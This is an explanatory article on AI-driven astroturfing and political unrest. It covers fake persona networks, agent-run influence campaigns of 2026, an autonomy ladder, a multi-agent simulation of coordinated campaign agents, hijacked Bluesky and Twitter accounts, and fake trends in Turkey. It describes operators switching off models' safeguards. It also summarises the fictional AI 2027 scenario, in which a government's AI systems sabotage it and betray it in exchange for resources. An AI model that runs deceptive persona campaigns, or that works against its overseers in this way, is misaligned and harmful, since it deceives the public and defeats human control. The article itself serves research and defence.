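# AI-Astroturfed Rebellion: Fake Online Crowds, Political Upheaval and How Leaders Respond

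## What is an AI-astroturfed rebellion?

An AI-astroturfed rebellion is an uprising started or enlarged by networks of AI personas posing as ordinary citizens. The idea combines two older subjects, online manipulation, in which an organised group invents supporters for its cause, and research into why people who dislike a government usually stay at home but sometimes revolt together. The parts have real examples, several from 2026, but no documented case runs from fake accounts to a fallen government. Much of the work is therefore to find out which steps are supported by evidence and which are conjecture.

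### Basic terms

Astroturfing means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. The word plays on "grassroots" and on AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. During a presidential election, South Korea's intelligence service ran a Twitter campaign whose participants posed as independent citizens. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) examines this well-known example.

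The people in such a campaign may be real. *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity* (2026) distinguishes the authenticity of the citizens from the sincerity of the sponsoring organisation, meaning how open it is about its role. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, use the term "cyborg propaganda" for a form in which only the sponsor is hidden. An organiser's app sends supporters AI-written posts, each in the supporter's own style, and the supporters publish them from their own verified accounts. An operator can also hijack a real person's account, using it without their consent.

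An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shape opinion or behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Astroturfing is one method such operations use. OpenAI disrupted one operation that promoted the website of a self-described "expert community", where 34 of 36 sampled articles were copied from elsewhere online.

A persona is an invented online identity with a name, a picture, a history and a way of speaking. In August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said it had removed 35 accounts tied to Iran, some of which posed as everyday Americans, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026).

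A bot is an account run by software. In mid-2023, researchers found a network of more than a thousand bots promoting cryptocurrency scams and named it fox8, as one of the researchers recalled in Stuff (2026).

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human prompting. US officials and security researchers said in the news report *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026) that hundreds of agents had opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok in recent months and filled them with political posts. They described these campaigns as crude. An AI swarm is a group of many agents that keep lasting identities, share information, adapt to feedback and pursue one influence goal. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms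 yet run influence operations at scale.

Regime change is the removal of a government or system of rule by revolt, coup, outside force or a mixture of these. In January 2011 Tunisia's president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, fled the country after four weeks of protest.

### From fake accounts to a fallen government

For AI personas to bring down a government, six things have to happen in order.

1. The accounts pass as people. Often they do not. The fox8 bots gave themselves away by posting ChatGPT's refusals, the stock sentences with which the chatbot declines a request. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes 575,000 dormant accounts, built as stock for scammers, with Hindi names that a native speaker would be very unlikely to use.

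2. The posts reach an audience. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that paid people to run fake American accounts, was busy on Twitter, yet 1% of users saw 70% of its content, as Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) recount in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. Connectivity sets another limit. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite an estimate that 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, against 74% worldwide, though the connected minority includes journalists and officials who can pass a claim on by radio and word of mouth.

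3. Readers change their beliefs, or their sense of what other people believe. Researchers detected no effect of the 2016 Russian operation on opinions or turnout. Changing the sense of what others believe may matter more for a rebellion. Someone who already detests the government may stay at home because she supposes that few others do, and a synthetic consensus, the false impression that many independent people agree, could move her without telling her anything new about the government.

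4. Some of those readers go out onto the streets. Liking a post costs nothing, whereas marching can cost a job or a life. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues suggest that swarms could work from the edges of social networks, where early mobilisation often begins. They offer this as a projection, with no case behind it.

5. The protest splits the elite or the security forces. Ministers resign, or soldiers refuse to fire. Without such a split a very large protest can fail. Iran's rulers met protests with a crackdown in January 2026 and were still in power when the United States and Israel began air strikes on 28 February, two dates that Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* sets side by side.

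6. The government falls. A split can also end in a civil war, or in a purge that leaves the leader stronger than before.

Any of the six links can fail, and a government falls by this route only if all of them hold. If p₁ is the chance that the accounts pass as people, p₂ the chance that they then reach an audience, and so on, the chance that the government falls is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆. This is about 1.6% if each link has a 50% chance of holding, and about 26% if each has an 80% chance. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has measured the six chances. The chances also vary together. An unpopular and divided government makes the third, fourth and fifth links all more likely to hold, so a campaign that would be hopeless in one country might need little effort to succeed in another.

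Evidence for one link in the chain is weak evidence for the next. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* describes a state-backed Iranian campaign whose AI-created accounts had nearly 80,000 followers, but that figure doesn't show whether any of them changed an opinion or went to a demonstration. The best-documented effects of AI so far are on production, at the start of the chain. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reports that campaigns using AI now produce material faster and in larger amounts. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question.

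### Three cases that people confuse

The purest form of an AI-astroturfed rebellion would be one with no real movement behind it at the start. The operator would have to supply the anger, the apparent crowd and finally an actual crowd, so all six links would depend on the fakes. The phrase "AI-astroturfed rebellion" brings this version to mind, but it is the hardest to achieve because invented people cannot gather in person, and the real people who must eventually turn out need their own reasons to do so.

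It is much easier to enlarge a grievance that people already have. In August 2026 the platform X said it had found 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*. About 200 of them, or one in a thousand, were posting against AI data centres and amplifying posts by real American citizens. X has an interest in the matter because it belongs to the same corporate group as xAI, which builds such data centres. That doesn't make the finding false, but evidence that Chinese bots posted about data centres doesn't show that opposition to data centres is Chinese.

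The opposite mistake is to call a real revolt or movement fake. After strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, viral posts claimed that Russian bots supporting Germany's AfD party, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and Britain's Reform UK had fallen silent. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* tested the claim and found no notable decline in activity. A government facing an uprising, rather than a political movement, can make the same accusation with far more at stake. It can also benefit from the liar's dividend, which is the ability to dismiss true evidence as fake once fakes are common. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that people could attack real users by falsely calling them bots.

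Finding fake accounts therefore does not settle which case one is looking at. It is more useful to know how many people would have protested without them, but counting accounts cannot establish that. Coordination is also a poor test, because genuine protest movements post in sudden bursts, share slogans and follow organisers too. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues concede that such movements are difficult to tell apart from malicious AI coordination. Cyborg propaganda makes this even harder, because the person posting is real and may sincerely agree with the words.

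### Who might run one

Foreign states are the operators mentioned most often. They usually want a rival to be weaker, more divided or friendlier, and overthrowing its government is their most ambitious goal. Some operations aim for this, such as PRISONBREAK, whose AI-assisted personas urged Iranians to revolt. Many have more modest aims. The state-backed Iranian campaign spread memes and views hostile to the Republican Party, and the Russian operation of 2016 sought, among other things, to sow uncertainty and distrust. An operator that wants to spread distrust can succeed without any protests, and may even welcome exposure, because news that a platform is full of fakes also spreads distrust.

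Domestic factions want to take power or keep it. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues judge that the most immediate risk for conflict-affected African states may come from governments and their domestic challengers. During Uganda's 2021 election, for example, Facebook suspended government-related accounts for coordinated, inauthentic behavior, and access to Facebook in the country was then cut off. A challenger could use fake accounts to make a movement look unstoppable. Less obviously, a sitting government could use them to make the country look ungovernable. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe how coordinated doubt about courts and electoral commissions could lead the public to accept "emergency" measures, such as postponing an election.

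Clients who want distance from an operation can hire a private firm to run it. This complicates attribution, the work of establishing who is behind an operation and with what confidence, because an investigator who has found the contractor may still not know who paid. US officials and researchers traced two of the 2026 agent campaigns to private Israeli companies. One was the Tel Aviv firm IntelEye, according to two people with knowledge of the campaign cited in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*. Its agents created thousands of accounts that joined discussions of Israel's coming election. The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, which makes it hard to infer what a client might have wanted. Leaked documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy point to AI-assisted operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan, as Axios reported in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered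 era* (2025). Kunst and colleagues also cite LogiVote, a platform that writes a different comment for each user to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

In some scenarios the operator is itself an AI system. *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast, has an ending in which surprisingly widespread pro-democracy protests break out in China around 2030. The government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and the protests grow into a bloodless, drone-assisted coup that American and Chinese superintelligences had planned for years. The Chinese system's goals are computing power, resources and endless research tasks, not democracy, and it betrays the government it serves in exchange for a larger share of resources in space. *AI 2027* does not describe the protests as fake. The AI's decisive act comes at the fifth link, where it disables the security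 forces' response, and a system that already ran a state's defences would have little need for a fake crowd. The scenario is fiction, so it offers a possible motive and mechanism but no evidence that either is likely.

### The leader's response

The subject also includes how leaders interpret and respond to unrest. They can concede, use force, shut down a platform or blame a foreign enemy. Some scholars also study diversionary conflict, in which a leader starts or escalates a dispute abroad to relieve political trouble at home. Fake accounts affect these choices even when they have persuaded nobody, because a leader can cite them as evidence for the false conclusion that the unrest is not genuine.

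Suppose a government doubles the price of bread and 20,000 people protest in the capital. A firm working for a domestic rival of the president adds 500 AI personas, which post that the whole country is rising up. The security service finds the personas, notices that some of them use servers in a neighbouring state, and tells the president that the neighbour is responsible. The president announces that the protests are a foreign attack, arrests the organisers and moves troops to the border. Some citizens rally behind the president. The protesters know that nobody paid them, so they conclude that the president lies about everything, and more of them come out. The neighbour, which had done nothing, now has troops on its border and a reason to want the president gone, so it starts running the kind of personas it had been falsely accused of running.

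## How do networks of AI personas work?

The operator of a conventional botnet writes a message and schedules hundreds of accounts to post it, hoping that the platform's ranking system will treat the burst of activity as popularity. The accounts follow a fixed script, so they can't hold a conversation, and a person has to write every new message. The Russian operation of 2016 instead employed people who could argue and improvise, but it had to pay them, and each person could run only so many accounts.

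Language models take over much of the writing, and AI agents can also take over part of running the network. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues set out the idea of a malicious AI swarm in an article in *Science*. They think combining language models with agents gives an operator five new abilities.

### From botnet to swarm

Networks of AI personas no longer need constant orders to coordinate. One operator could run thousands of personas that react to events around them and synchronise with a central system only occasionally. Groups of agents might even develop their own norms and drop their original ones, which would be a problem for the operator too. Agents can also map who talks to whom, pick out the communities that matter to a campaign and tailor messages to each. They can imitate people more closely by giving each account its own slang, pictures and posting habits. This may help them evade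 older detection methods, which look for accounts that behave too much alike. They can test many versions of a message and spread whichever gets the best response. They can also stay in a community for months or years at little cost, long enough for other members to get used to them.

The evidence for these abilities is uneven. Platform reports from 2026 contain many examples of close imitation, but the large-scale self-optimisation that Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe, with possibly millions of small experiments, is a projection.

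A list of abilities also doesn't tell an investigator whether a particular network is a swarm. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues therefore propose five dimensions, each of them a matter of degree:

- Multiplicity: there are several agents or personas, not one system that produces text.
- Coordination: their actions serve one campaign, even if each message looks independent.
- Persistence: they keep an identity, a memory or a role over time.
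- Adaptation: they change their behaviour in response to engagement, platform conditions, opposing messages or political events.
- Collective agency: as a group they divide up tasks, share information and revise tactics with less human direction than a conventional campaign needs.

The criteria do not include size, so ten agents could in principle qualify, whereas the 575,000 dormant accounts that Meta found had multiplicity and little else. The two papers' definitions also differ in strictness. The *Science* article requires minimal human oversight and the ability to work across platforms, while the later paper requires only "some degree of operational autonomy". A network that stayed on X under a human supervisor could be a swarm only under the later paper's definition.

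### The autonomy ladder

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues also sort AI-assisted campaigns into four levels. A hypothetical campaign against a fuel tax shows how the levels differ.

1. AI-assisted content production. An employee asks a chatbot for twenty posts against the tax, chooses the best ones and publishes them.
2. Coordinated synthetic personas. A taxi driver, a nurse and a student, none of whom exists, each complain about the tax in their own way. The employee still decides what they talk about and when.
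3. Adaptive multi-agent campaigning. The agents register that the nurse's posts about ambulances get more replies than the taxi driver's posts about fares. They shift the whole campaign towards ambulances, with little supervision.
4. Goal-revising swarms. The agents drop the tax as a lost cause and start a campaign about police violence, because it serves the operator's wider aim of unrest better.

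Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues acknowledge that the fourth level is speculative. They also warn against two mistakes that make a campaign look more advanced than it is. The first is to treat coordination as evidence of autonomy, even though one person can schedule a thousand accounts to act together. The second is to infer from varied wording that a system is pursuing a goal, even though a single request to a chatbot can yield a thousand differently worded posts.

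### What operators have deployed

Many documented uses of AI belong at the first level. In each of the following cases, the gain was in staff time. DiResta reports that propagandists working for the Iranian state used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write the guiding principles of their influence work and to help prepare the funeral of the Supreme Leader. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used Claude to produce articles. The Iranian case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a team, probably at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, that used ChatGPT to write English-language material aimed mainly at Americans. *Generative propaganda* (Wack,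 Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a propaganda site with ties to Russia that published more articles after it adopted generative AI. A survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

An early system at the second level was a Russian bot farm that the US Justice Department disrupted in July 2024, when it seized two domains and searched 968 accounts on X. According to the US government, an editor at the Russian state broadcaster RT organised the development of its software, Meliorator, and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up the organisation that used it. Meliorator produced fake identities in bulk. Its operators called these identities "souls" and the actions assigned to them "thoughts", but the thoughts were preset routines such as posting, liking and sharing.

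Claude had a larger role in a later commercial operation. According to Candid.Technology, it wrote for more than 100 personas and also decided when each should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The operation promoted clients' views on European, Iranian, Kenyan and Emirati politics. Deciding when to like a post is much easier than recognising that a tactic has failed and replacing it, so the operation probably still belongs at the second level.

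By 2026 the personas had become more elaborate. Every influence network that Meta described in its August report used generative AI in some form. One Russian network invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute, and staffed it with analysts and former officials who did not exist. It gave them portraits, biographies, research papers and videos in which the same invented face spoke to the camera. Despite this work and about $6,400 of advertising, its Facebook Pages gained only around 200 followers and its Instagram accounts around 200 more.

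A network for hire based in Israel divided its effort differently, between main accounts that posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists, and clusters of much simpler automated accounts around them. The simpler accounts used AI to write comments that fitted each post, which made the main accounts look busy. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". About 248,000 accounts followed the network's Instagram accounts, a far better result than the Burke Institute's, although some of those followers may be fake. The comments responded to individual posts, but Meta doesn't describe the system changing its strategy, so this network also fits the second level.

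The new networks still use some old methods. Meta traced another operation, which targeted ten countries, to a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria. The operation used language models to write original articles under the names of invented journalists, but one group of its accounts posted identical text in quick succession, as a botnet would have done ten years earlier.

A persona must also suit the place it claims to come from. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that language models perform worse in African languages than in English, and may get local politics and history wrong even when their grammar is correct. An operator can make up for this by hiring local people. The shortage of data that weakens the models in these languages also weakens the automated systems that look for fakes, so speakers of small languages are less protected than the models' mistakes alone would suggest.

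In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues (2025) discussed leaked internal documents about the plans of GoLaxy, a Chinese company. Lawfare's summary describes a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates resilient personas. It lists the 2020 Hong Kong protests and Taiwan's 2024 election among the targets. An opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) links GoLaxy's public platform to supercomputers made by the Chinese firm Sugon and to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model.

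These details don't all belong to one system. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, after both the protests and the election, so neither operation could have used it. A system that profiles people and keeps adjusting its personas to them would approach the third level. But a company's internal papers may describe what it hopes to sell as well as what it has built, and Axios wrote only that GoLaxy "seems to be" using generative AI in this way. The documents support placing GoLaxy at the second level, with plans for the third.

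### A simulated campaign

A simulation shows the third level more closely than any of these cases. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) built a small imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on the same language model. Ten were campaign agents, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they had at the start. The other 40 stood in for ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 were sympathetic to the campaign's side and half were opposed.

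The simulation ran for 50 rounds. In each round an agent received up to 100 recommended posts, half from accounts it followed and half from others chosen at random. It could then post, comment, share, follow or stay silent, drawing on a memory of earlier rounds.

The researchers compared three conditions, with three runs of each:

- Common goal: each campaign agent had the objective but no information about who else was pursuing it.
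- Teammate awareness: each campaign agent also had the names of the other nine.
- Collective decision-making: the ten also entered a private discussion every five rounds. They received summaries of how their posts had performed, and each proposed three recommendations. A separate agent combined the proposals and returned the top five as a shared strategy.

The measures covered how the campaign agents behaved and how the others responded. Density is the share of possible links among the campaign agents that formed. Overlap measures how far each pair of campaign agents re-shared the same posts, on a scale from 0 to 1. A cascade is an original post plus all the re-shares and comments that follow from it.

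| Measure | Common goal | Teammate awareness | Collective decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Density of links among campaign agents | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Overlap in re-shared posts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
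| Average number of posts in a cascade | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing who their teammates were led agents to coordinate nearly as strongly as deliberating together did. They suggest that the agents learned by imitation. One agent, for example, said it re-shared a post because several teammates had already engaged with it.

The conclusion holds best for relations inside the group, where the names alone raised density as much as deliberation did. With only ten agents, though, there are few possible links, which the researchers acknowledge can hide differences between the two stronger conditions. Deliberation made more difference to the campaign's reach. Ordinary agents' re-shares rose by 0.44 per post between the first condition and the third, and the names alone account for 0.27 of that, or about 60%. They account for about 40% of the increase in overlap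 in re-shared posts. Neither condition brought the campaign a more varied audience.

It is also unclear exactly what the middle condition tested. The paper's main text says that the agents never received explicit guidelines for coordination, but its appendix describes the teammate prompt as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the agents received more than a list of names, and those instructions partly explain the study's most striking result.

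The study was also limited to one model, one hashtag and nine runs in all, and the share of posts with the hashtag varied widely between runs of the first condition. The ordinary users were the same language model with different instructions, so how readily they picked up the hashtag is a poor guide to how people would react.

Even in the first condition, without any names, 82% of the campaign agents' re-shares went to one another. If this carries over to real platforms, a network could act together without a chain of command for investigators to find. Genuine supporters of a cause do much the same when they recognise one another's posts, so this coordination would look more like a real movement.

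### Open-weight models

Orlando and colleagues could run the study on their own machines because they used Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. News reports usually call such models "open-source". The study needed a modest amount of computing. Each round took about an hour on a machine with data-centre graphics processors, so all nine runs took roughly 450 hours.

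A closed model, by contrast, stays on its company's servers. Anthropic and OpenAI could cut off the operators described above because the requests passed through their systems. No company can do this to an operator who runs an open-weight model on private hardware, as Brookings researcher Kyle Chan explained in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*. Such an operator can also switch off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse, and US officials said operators had done this in most of the campaigns they examined in 2026.

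A campaign needs working accounts and an audience as well as cheap text. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite experiments in which small open-weight models on ordinary computers wrote short political messages in the voice of a given persona. They add that the experiments don't establish what a complete campaign would cost, and that nobody has tested such small models in real coordinated campaigns.

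Open-weight models also leave investigators with less evidence. If an operator uses Claude or ChatGPT, the company can examine the requests and see how much a person contributed. Outsiders may see only the accounts and posts of an operator who runs a downloaded model, so they must infer how much the person did. This could make campaigns on closed models look more dependent on people than campaigns on open ones, even where the difference is small.

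### The campaigns of 2026

The strongest claims about agents in real campaigns come from The New York Times. In *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), US officials and security researchers described the same basic sequence for campaigns linked to China, Iran and Israeli companies. They said the operators downloaded Chinese open-weight models, built agents on them and left the agents to open and run the fake accounts.

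The investigation gives few details about the Chinese campaign beyond its state backing, too few to place it on the ladder.

Meta's August report appears to describe the same Iranian campaign, so more is known about it. The Instagram accounts in the network of 35 that Meta removed had about 79,400 followers, which fits the Times's figure of nearly 80,000. In both descriptions, the personas claimed to live in American cities, shared memes, attacked the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. The match is a fairly safe inference, though neither source states it.

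If it is right, the two descriptions differ on how much of the work was automated. The officials described agents that did nearly everything, while Meta described human operators who managed a few dozen accounts and said that only some of the content was AI-generated. A small team could run 35 accounts by hand. Perhaps the officials had intelligence about the operators' methods that Meta lacked, or perhaps they applied a general description of the four campaigns to one that fitted it less well. The published evidence doesn't settle this, and on Meta's description alone the network would belong at the second level.

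IntelEye is the only operator in the investigation to have given its own version of events. Former employees of NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, founded the firm in 2023. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports that, according to co-founder Maor Sellek, IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to autonomous agents built on DeepSeek. He said that only about 1,000 of the accounts worked, and that the agents used them to comment on posts and boost engagement, without much success.

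Sellek denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and said the work was defensive research into how people might misuse models with weak safeguards, and how to detect it. The denial mostly concerns motive, since the company accepts that its agents used the accounts to comment on posts. The company also has a reason to play down its results, but the figures are still informative because nine in ten accounts failed before they had a chance to persuade anyone. Autonomous agents in control of accounts would put IntelEye somewhere between the second and third levels. Neither the officials nor the company described agents that revised their tactics when their comments had little effect.

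### Did agents run every stage?

According to the US officials, this was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign, from creating the accounts to coordinating the messages. A month later, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating on a large scale. The two statements seem to conflict, and news coverage has sharpened the contrast. The Times used the word "autonomous" in its headline, while its article described minimal human interaction. Adelson (2026), writing in Hebrew for the Israeli news site ynet, went further and said the new bot armies no longer need a human operator in the background.

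The statements are compatible because agents that handle "every stage" of the work are not "fully autonomous" if people direct them. In the 2026 campaigns, people selected the models, switched off the safeguards and decided which country to target. If Sellek is right that IntelEye bought its accounts, the agents in that campaign did not handle even the first stage.

The Times added to the confusion by shortening a quotation from Meta. It quoted Meta as saying that AI now sits within automated systems that produce and distribute content "with minimal human intervention", but the sentence in Meta's report continues "per unit of output". Someone who spends an eight-hour day setting up a system that then posts 10,000 comments has made every important decision, even though their work averages about three seconds per comment.

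The other difference is scale. One campaign had about 1,000 working accounts, and another had 35 if the Iranian match is correct. Both are small compared with the networks that platforms routinely remove. Meta wrote in August that it had not yet seen extensive, large-scale use of agentic tools, and that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still held back full automation. Meta has an interest in showing that its defences work, while the officials spoke anonymously and the published accounts of their findings include no technical data. Still, both sources called attention to a new method while describing its use so far as limited or crude.

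Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed operations to come before autonomous ones. People would supply local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms, while models would supply volume, translation and variety. The campaigns of 2026 fit this expectation well. They also show that agents now help run campaigns as well as write for them, so the most advanced campaigns are moving from the second level towards the third.

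The gap between the second and third levels would matter in an uprising, where the situation can change within an hour. When police shoot a protester or a minister resigns, a second-level network keeps following its old script until a person changes it, while a third-level network could change course by itself across every persona at once. To show that a campaign had reached the third level, investigators would need records of agents that changed tactics after an event or a setback without instructions from a person. The published accounts of the 2026 campaigns contain no such records.

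## Why do operators hijack real people's accounts?

Taking over a real person's account is quicker than building up a fake one, because the owner has already given it followers and a history. Nine in ten of the accounts that IntelEye bought never worked. A new persona that does get past a platform's checks still has no followers or history, and an operator may need months to build either.

A hijacked account already has a history, followers and perhaps a reputation, as well as an identity that readers can check. Someone who doubts a false post from an economics professor's hijacked account can look the professor up and find a genuine university page and published papers. The account's history matters more where formal verification is rare. Bluesky, a social network that competes with X, had about 41 million users at the end of 2025 and had verified 4,327 accounts, although about 309,000 others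 had linked their usernames to their own websites (Bluesky, 2026).

An operator can also impersonate someone without hijacking their account. In *Operation Overload*, Fecher, Warren and colleagues (2026) studied a Russian network known as Matryoshka. In January and February 2025, the network opened Bluesky accounts in the names of moderately well-known people, from political candidates to university staff, who used Twitter but had not yet joined Bluesky. The accounts promoted right-wing German politics around that year's federal election. But an impersonator doesn't get the real person's followers or account history, and the real person may appear on the platform at any time.

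The main drawback of hijacking an account, compared with inventing one, is that the real owner can delete the post, recover the account and tell followers what happened. Owners of busy accounts are likely to notice soonest. Operators may keep control of a dormant account for longer, but many of its followers may be inactive too.

### The Bluesky hijackings of 2026

Between April and May 2026, hijackers used hundreds of Bluesky accounts to post fake news reports without the owners' knowledge. The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* describes victims who were influential in their fields but mostly not famous, including journalists, professors, a Texas pollster and an anime artist. Hijackers used a Hollywood filmmaker's account to post an AI-altered video in which a Canadian police official appeared to criticise France's president, Emmanuel Macron.

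Owners often didn't know that their accounts had been hijacked. Ben Gilbert, an economist at the Colorado School of Mines who rarely posts, learned from a New York Times reporter that his account was blaming a police shortage in France on the country's support for Ukraine. Pamela Wood, a political reporter in Baltimore, was on holiday when Bluesky suspended her account. It had posted a false story linking Ukraine to the man charged with trying to assassinate Donald Trump. Many others found out only when Bluesky locked them out.

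Researchers at Clemson University, working with the dTeam, a group of internet monitors, attributed the campaign to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under American, European and British sanctions, and identified it as part of Matryoshka. Press coverage gives their conclusion but not the technical evidence. The posts' themes are consistent with the attribution, since most concerned France, a leading supporter of Ukraine, or Armenia, which was about to hold elections that could move it further from Moscow. Matryoshka had also used real people's names on Bluesky a year earlier. The Social Design Agency did not respond to a request for comment.

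The figure of "hundreds" comes largely from Clemson's Darren Linvill, who told the news agency AFP that he had tracked at least a couple of hundred hijacked accounts and thought the true number was far higher. Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (2026), which carries the AFP story, also reports that Bluesky had removed 4,907 accounts so far in 2026 for any kind of state-backed influence activity. That total is not a count of hijackings, and it may leave out many of them because Bluesky suspended some hijacked accounts until their owners reclaimed them.

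Bluesky said that nobody had breached its systems and that the attackers had probably used login details leaked in other data breaches. It described most of the accounts as older and dormant. That fits with reports of prominent victims, because someone can be well known in their profession and hardly use Bluesky, as Gilbert's case shows. Linvill thought the campaign looked more targeted than earlier uses of stolen accounts. But if Bluesky is right about the leaks, the operators could choose only among people whose details had already leaked.

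The posts reached few people. They averaged 50 views before Bluesky took them down, and the company removed up to a couple of thousand. That suggests about 100,000 views on a platform with 42 million users. By comparison, millions of people saw an earlier set of Matryoshka videos, which were fabricated news reports claiming that the US Agency for International Development had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine.

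The operators may not have cared much how many people saw the posts. According to The Star, Matryoshka seems to want fact-checkers to debunk its stories, because a debunking spreads the claim further. Russian news outlets also cite the fabricated posts as if they came from the West. One post from a real American journalist's account would give them something to cite even if only 50 people saw it. Joseph Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, told AFP that Matryoshka's impact comes more from how the public perceives it than from its power to persuade, and called it "a perception hack".

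Russian operators still use other methods besides hijacking accounts. By November 2026 Matryoshka was spreading fake videos and posts in the style of France 24 and Euronews about "secret prisons" in Ukraine, according to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots launch disinfo campaign* (2026). In the same month a different Russian network, Portal Kombat, began registering new accounts on servers that use Bluesky's underlying protocol. IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026) explains that these accounts are meant to publish thousands of copies of the same post to flood AI language models with pro-Russian text. Because these posts are aimed at language models, the network has little need for the reputation of a real person such as a professor.

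### Fake trends in Turkey

Operators can also use hijacked accounts to make more people seem to be discussing a topic, even if no one reads the posts. Twitter (now X) listed trending topics, which many people took as a guide to what the public was talking about. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2021) found in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* that networks of fake and hijacked accounts had been manufacturing trends in Turkey since 2015.

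The researchers began by reading the first ten posts behind each trend in a random sample. They labelled a trend fake if those posts had disappeared soon after publication and followed an obviously automatic pattern. Typically, each post was a string of unrelated dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", with the trending phrase attached. The researchers had also let the network control a decoy account, which posted the same kind of nonsense 563 times in six months. This confirmed that the pattern came from the operators.

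The researchers then built a simple classifier to look for this pattern in a 1% sample of all tweets. On test data, it flagged no genuine trends as fake and missed about 1% of the fake ones. It found 19,485 fake trending phrases and 108,682 accounts that had promoted them between June 2015 and September 2019. Both figures are minimums, because the classifier could not detect trends faked in other ways and the sample left out most tweets.

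Fake trends were more common near the top of Turkey's trends list. On an average day, they made up 47% of the trends that reached the top five and 27% of those that reached the top ten. Both figures cover eleven weeks in the summer of 2019, starting just before the rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election. Across the top 50 from 2015 to 2019, the share was 6.6%, which the researchers consider an underestimate. *Mass scale manipulation of Twitter Trends discovered* (2021), the announcement by the researchers' university, EPFL, overstates the problem by reporting that 47% of local trends in Turkey were fake without limiting the figure to the top five.

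To find out who owned the accounts, the researchers examined 1,031 that were still active in March 2019. Of these, 486 looked human, with original posts and real conversations, and the researchers suspected that most or all of them had been hijacked. Their best evidence was conflicting political posts within this group. Many of the users openly supported the opposition, and 104 had posted an opposition candidate's slogan. Yet 43 accounts in the group had posted "We love Erdoğan", a slogan for Turkey's president, in posts that soon disappeared.

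The 47% hijacking rate can't be extended to all 108,682 accounts. The sample included only accounts that had survived until 2019, and Twitter may have been slower to suspend accounts that real people were using.

The researchers also contacted 13 of the apparent victims and confirmed that someone else had partial control of their accounts. Some had no idea. Others knew but felt helpless, or thought the problem too minor to deal with because the posts disappeared so quickly. Because these owners kept using their accounts, the operators avoided much of the usual downside of hijacking.

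The researchers concluded that the operators were selling a service to anyone who would pay, because the same groups of accounts promoted rival parties. Of the 6,566 fake phrases from 2019, about a third were advertisements, mainly for betting sites, 19% were appeals to the government, for example for jobs or pardons, and only 12% were about politics.

Some of the fake trends did draw in real people. In September 2018 the network pushed a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out" onto the trending list, which caused a public controversy. Several academic studies later treated the hashtag as a spontaneous expression of public feeling. Rebekah Overdorf, one of the researchers, called the trend "completely fabricated". That is true of how it began, but the people who then argued about it were real, and resentment of Syrian refugees existed without the hashtag.

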